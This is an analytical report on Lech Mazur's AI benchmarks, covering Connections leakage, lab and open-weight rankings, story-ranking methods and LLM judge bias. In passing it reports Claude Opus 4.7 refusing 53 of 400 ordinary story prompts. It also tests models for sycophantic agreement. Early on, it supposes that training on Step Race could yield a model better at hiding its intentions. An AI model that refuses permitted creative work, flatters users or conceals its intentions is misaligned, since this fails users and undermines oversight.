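Connections is less likely to mark correct work wrong, because the *Times* supplies a fixed answer to each puzzle. OpenAI's method for detecting leaks would complement Mazur's. Anyone could give a model the number or date of an old Connections puzzle, without the words, and ask for the four groups. A correct answer would show that the puzzle had leaked, and the test wouldn't depend on whether newer puzzles are harder.

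### Tests as training targets

A public test can go wrong even if its answers don't leak. If it is scored automatically, a lab can use it to train models. For example, a lab could run Step Race many thousands of times and reward the winners, which might produce a model that is better at hiding its intentions.

In the LessWrong thread *What's the deal with evals*, a commenter suggested that funders like evaluations partly because AI companies like them. Mazur replied in early 2025 that it depends on the evaluation, and sorted his own tests into harmful, harmless and helpful ones.

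He then suggested designing tests to help create "defensive AIs", which would protect people from other AIs or from people using them. Mazur thought it might be better to keep such tests "private and independent". He wrote that building a protective AI "might be the best we can hope for", because capabilities were growing fast, companies and countries were racing each other, and there had been little concern for an international treaty at the recent AI summit in Paris.

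The comment leaves practical questions open. The people building a defensive system have to use the defensive test, so it can't be private from everyone, and its scores become less trustworthy the more often developers use them to select models. Testing closed models also makes the questions less private, because Mazur has to send them to the companies that made the models, a risk he conceded in the Grok 4 argument. Keeping a test private prevents outsiders from checking it.

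Most of Mazur's own tests are largely public. The *Times* publishes the Connections puzzles, and he has pointed LessWrong readers to an archive of the ones he used; only the combinations with trick words are unpublished. By his own reasoning, Step Race has a stronger claim to secrecy, but its rules are on GitHub. Being public may be an advantage for the confabulation test. It would be good if a lab trained its models to stop inventing facts so that they ranked higher on its leaderboard, as long as they didn't do it by refusing to answer.

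A year later OpenAI also endorsed private tests. It pointed to its own GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the work, and asked universities and other companies to invest in similar tests. A test that a lab runs on its own models is private but not independent, so it meets only half of Mazur's suggestion.

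## Differences between labs and between open and closed models

When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it took first place on Mazur's Extended NYT Connections test but did less well on his other tests. On July 12 he posted on X that it had come fifth in Step Race with a rating of 7.9, behind OpenAI's o3, which had 9.4. The next day he wrote that his tests so far showed "very solid improvements in reasoning", citing Connections, but "little improvement in other areas", citing creative writing.

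Mazur's Step Race is a game of talk and secret moves, with no word puzzles, but Saleem wrote in *xAI's Grok 4 Performs Poorly On A Dynamic Strategic Challenge*, on the technology site Wccftech, that it uses Connections puzzles. theGeek, a games and technology site, repeated the mistake. A reader of either article would conclude that Grok 4 came fifth at Connections, when it actually came first.

Saleem also suspected overfitting, meaning that Grok 4 had memorized the standard benchmarks and failed when it couldn't rely on memorized answers. Mazur's results don't support that very well. Grok 4 kept its Connections lead on the newest puzzles, and fifth place in a game against other strong models isn't a failure. A model can be better at puzzles than at bluffing, as o1 was when it led Connections and came ninth in the Elimination Game.

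A more ordinary explanation is how xAI trained Grok 4. According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, xAI said it used ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning as it had for Grok 3's reasoning. That training relies on checkable answers, so it should help more with puzzles than with short stories.

Outside tests support Mazur's view of Grok 4's reasoning. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reports that Grok 4 scored about 16% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 9.9% for GPT-5, though Grok 4 cost roughly three to five times as much per task. As for the model's weaknesses, the LessWrong review *Grok 4 Various Things* found it competitive on work that closely resembled its training or a benchmark, but worse than o3 for most practical purposes.

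### The order of the labs

On Mazur's Connections leaderboard in December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first, and xAI's Grok 4, with 91.7, was also ahead of OpenAI's new GPT-5.2. Four months later Mazur published a new ranking of 23 models at story writing, and the order was very different. These are some of its rows:

| Rank | Model | Rating | Chance of beating another model in the table |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
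| 1 | GPT-5.4, extra high | 4.04 | 92% |
| 3 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.34 | 87% |
| 7 | Mistral Medium (August 2025) | 1.66 | 70% |
| 8 | Kimi K2.5 | 0.83 | 60% |
| 15 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.71 | 40% |
| 18 | Grok 4.1 Fast | −1.42 | 32% |
| 21 | GPT-OSS-120B | −3.42 | 13% |
| 23 | Grok 4.20 beta | −5.72 | 2% |

OpenAI and Anthropic took the first six places. Gemini 3.1 Pro is newer than the Gemini that led Connections, so age can't explain its low rank. It ranked just above Gemma 4 31B, a small open-weight model also from Google, and their uncertainty ranges overlap. The Grok results fit what Mazur wrote about Grok 4's writing nine months earlier, but Grok 4.20 did so much worse than Grok 4.1 Fast that something specific to the beta may have gone wrong.

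Models from the same lab also differ in skill. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came first, while its open-weight GPT-OSS-120B came 21st. In June, Doroshenko (2026) reported in *AI Benchmark Digest* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for first place in the PACT negotiation benchmark, by 2171 points to 2016.

Mazur's tests also found that models differ in how easily they give way when pushed. Gemini 3.1 Pro yields easily, but Mazur, writing as zone411, said of xAI's model, "good luck getting Grok to change its view". Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also resisted. On the sycophancy test, Mistral Large 3 and GPT-4.1 tended to agree with the narrator.

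It isn't obvious whether a model should change its position or keep it when a user pushes back. Changing it helps a user who is correcting a mistake, but a user who is wrong may be better off if the model doesn't. Choosing between Gemini and Grok on this basis would require knowing how often each was right before the pushback, which a test of whether models change position doesn't measure.

### How far to trust the story rankings

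Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes the older version of the story test, in which each model wrote 500 stories of about 400 to 500 words. Every story had to include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object, a setting and a motivation. Seven LLM judges answered 16 questions about each story, on topics such as plot, originality and how well the elements fitted in. The model's score was its average mark on a scale from 0 to 10.

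Comparisons between stories replaced these marks in April 2026. A judge reports which story is better and by how much. This avoids a common problem with marks out of ten, since a judge may give most competent stories nearly the same mark, and one judge's 7 may be another's 8.

To get a rating from the comparisons, he uses a method in the style of the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. In the textbook version, the quality of a model's stories varies randomly around a fixed level, and the chance that model *A* beats model *B* is

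*P*(*A* beats *B*) = Φ((*a* − *b*) / σ),

where *a* and *b* are the two ratings, σ is the spread of the differences in quality, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal ratings give 50%. The fitting procedure looks for the ratings that best match all the comparisons at once, so it can place two models that never met by how they did against common opponents. It needs to, because 23 models make 253 possible pairs and Mazur had direct results for 134.

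Mazur also lists ratings from the Bradley–Terry method, which in its usual form counts only which model won. Gemini 3.1 Pro is still 15th, so its poor result doesn't depend on the formula. The rankings at the top and bottom are less certain. GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.7 by only 6.11 to 6.06 under Bradley–Terry, and Grok 4.20 rises to third from the bottom. Grok 4.1 Fast and Baidu's Ernie 5 fall to about −15, the kind of extreme value that appears when a model has lost every comparison counted.

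Opus 4.7 refused 53 of 400 story prompts. Mazur rated it only on the stories it finished, so the rating doesn't reflect those refusals, which would matter to someone who wanted a story every time.

Ratings of this kind are hard to compare over time. GPT-5.4 had a rating of 4.04 in April. Doroshenko listed it at 3.2 in late May, when the table had grown to 25 models and GPT-5.4 had fallen to second place. The lower rating doesn't necessarily mean its stories got worse, because every rating depends on which other models are in the pool.

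Epoch AI stopped updating its copy of the benchmark because the scoring changed. Its capabilities index needs scores on a fixed scale, so it kept the old marks for 50 models as they stood on August 8, 2025. It also labels the old version "Flawed", as it does SWE-bench Verified, but gives no separate reason for the label. The scoring change does not show whether the old marks were wrong. Epoch AI may distrust the LLM judges, but that concern would apply to the new version as well.

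One weakness of LLM judges is that the order of the two stories can affect the verdict. Suppose story 1 deserves to win by *q* points, and the judge adds a bonus of *b* to whichever story comes first. The judge will report a lead for story 1 of *q* + *b* when it comes first and *q* − *b* when it comes second. The winner changes whenever *b* is larger than *q*, so mostly in close contests. If *b* is constant, subtracting it recovers *q*. Mazur makes a similar correction by measuring how much the judges favour side A and removing that from the margins, but this leaves any part of the bias that varies from story to story.

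He separately tests how often a model changes its verdict when the order of the two stories is swapped. In April 2026 The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), an issue of the same newsletter, listed the test's first results for 27 models. The best of them, MiMo V2 Pro from the Chinese company Xiaomi, changed its verdict in 19.8% of cases. Unless the stories are equally good, one of the two verdicts in each of those cases must be right, so the order alone would make only about 10% of this judge's individual verdicts wrong. The other 26 judges did worse. The rate also depends on how close in quality the paired stories are, so it can't be applied directly to the story rankings.

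Averaging over thousands of comparisons reduces this kind of error, but it can't remove a preference that all the judges share. Mazur has noticed that models from different labs tend to give their characters the same names, especially Elara and Elias. A judge model with the same tendency may well not mark a story down for using Elara again, though a human editor would. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear how reliable off-the-shelf LLM judges are on creative writing, and they built a test set of 2,480 pairs of stories from Reddit to measure this.

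Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks 15th even though Mazur's judges include Gemini models, so any favouritism judges show towards their own lab's models evidently wasn't enough to lift it higher. I trust the story table to show that LLM judges strongly prefer fiction by GPT-5.4 and the newer Claude models to fiction by Gemini and Grok. The table includes no ratings from human readers, so it doesn't show whether people would agree.

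### The open-weight gap on Connections

Mazur has said little about open-weight models as a group. In his early 2026 comments as zone411, he mentions Kimi K2.5's stubbornness and asks another developer about the results for GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, but he doesn't estimate how far such models are behind closed ones. This report's author calculated the lags below from Mazur's scores, counting the months since a closed model first reached the open model's score.

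| Open-weight model | Score | First closed model known to reach it | Lag |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 (original test) | 54.4 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 4 months |
| Best open model, December 2025 | 59.4 | o1, December 2024 | 12 months |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking, January 2026 | 78.3 | o1-pro, March 2025 | 10 months |
| GLM-5, February 2026 | 81.8 | o1-pro, March 2025 | 11 months |
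| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 92.7 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7 months |

The scores for Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 come from *GLM-5 Becomes Top Open-Weights Model on Extended NYT Connections Benchmark*, a short news item for people who run models on their own machines. The date for o1-pro is when Mazur could first test it.

The four-month figure for R1 understates how far behind it was, because o1-preview had scored nearly 33 points higher. Much of the apparent widening of the gap during 2025 may therefore be a delayed effect of OpenAI's jump in 2024. Open models quickly matched the lower part of that jump, then took more than a year over the rest. Even in December 2025, the best open model scored 11 points below o1's 70.8 on the extended test and 37 points below Gemini 3 Pro.

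Then they gained 33 points in about six months. The last score in that rise is GLM-5.2's 92.7, which The Aggregate Digest lists on a board called "NYT Connections Older Models", where it took first place from Sherlock Think Alpha by 0.2 points. The board can't include Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 with their usual scores, since all three scored above 92.7. GLM-5.2 was therefore first on that list but still behind the best closed models.

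The two leaderboards seem to be on the same scale. Sherlock Think Alpha scored 92.4 on Mazur's December leaderboard and 92.5 on this one, and a substantially easier or harder set of puzzles would probably have changed its score more. This is reassuring but doesn't prove the scales match, since it's only one model.

The seven-month lag for GLM-5.2 is also uncertain. Grok 4 scored 91.7 in July 2025, one point lower than GLM-5.2, and the standard error on a test of this size is about one point. If we treat the two scores as equal, the lag is 11 months. So the best estimate from Connections in mid-2026 is between 7 and 11 months. The gap in points had shrunk to about four, but that means little on a saturated test.

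The story table shows a similar lag. In April 2026 no open-weight model in it had matched Mistral Medium, a closed model from August 2025, so open models were at least eight months behind. Yet three open models, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, ranked above Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closed flagship Google had released that February.

### Other estimates of the gap

The LessWrong study *How far behind are open models?* (2026) used 17 benchmarks and about 110 measurements. It set a series of score thresholds for each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model crossing each one. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks, whose questions aren't publicly available, and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since, which matches the Connections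 figures up to the end of 2025.

The study suggests that developers of open models may filter public test questions out of their training data less thoroughly, or train more directly for the tests. Some of the difference may have other causes. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to protect private questions, and a faulty installation can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test the study counts as private, and this access could make closed models look further ahead than they are.

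Epoch AI found a shorter lag, averaging four months from January to late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times on resampled data. Its rule was generous, counting an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the leading model in at least 5% of the recalculations.

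Whether Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, had caught up with leading closed models depends on the definition. Its index score was 151.6, above the 150.0 of GPT-5 from August 2025 but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025. If catching up means having a higher score, Kimi had caught up with GPT-5 but not Gemini. Under the 5% rule, it could also count as level with Gemini, because the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. Requiring a higher score raises Epoch AI's average lag from four months to six.

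Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of tests. Epoch AI needs models with many public benchmark results, and it warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so its figure may be too low. The six-month figure under the stricter rule matches the top of the LessWrong study's range for public tests. The results of the two analyses are much closer than "four months" and "eight to ten" suggest.

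Connections is partly public and partly private, and its lag of seven to eleven months looks closer to the figure for private tests, possibly because it depends so heavily on reasoning. In the LessWrong study, the gap was larger on reasoning tests than on others, but all three reasoning tests were private, so the effect of reasoning can't be separated from the effect of privacy. The puzzles are also easier for models that know American phrases and brand names, which may put Chinese models at some disadvantage.

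Other measurements from spring 2026 point to a sizeable gap on hard problems. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in April that the three best open models scored 34% to 36% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, against 44% for GPT-5.5. Each of the three has at least a trillion parameters, so hardly anyone could run them at home, though anyone can download them. The same month, the US government's AI testing centre put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the leading American systems.

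Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), which relays that official estimate, argued in July that the gap might have collapsed. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights the company planned to release later that month, had passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena's ranking of text models while costing 40% less. Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.8 as its flagship with Claude Fable 5 in June, so Kimi K3 was months at most behind one major lab, on one ranking. In April, Kimi K2.5 had beaten Gemini 3.1 Pro at writing stories, but GPT-5.4 was far ahead of both.
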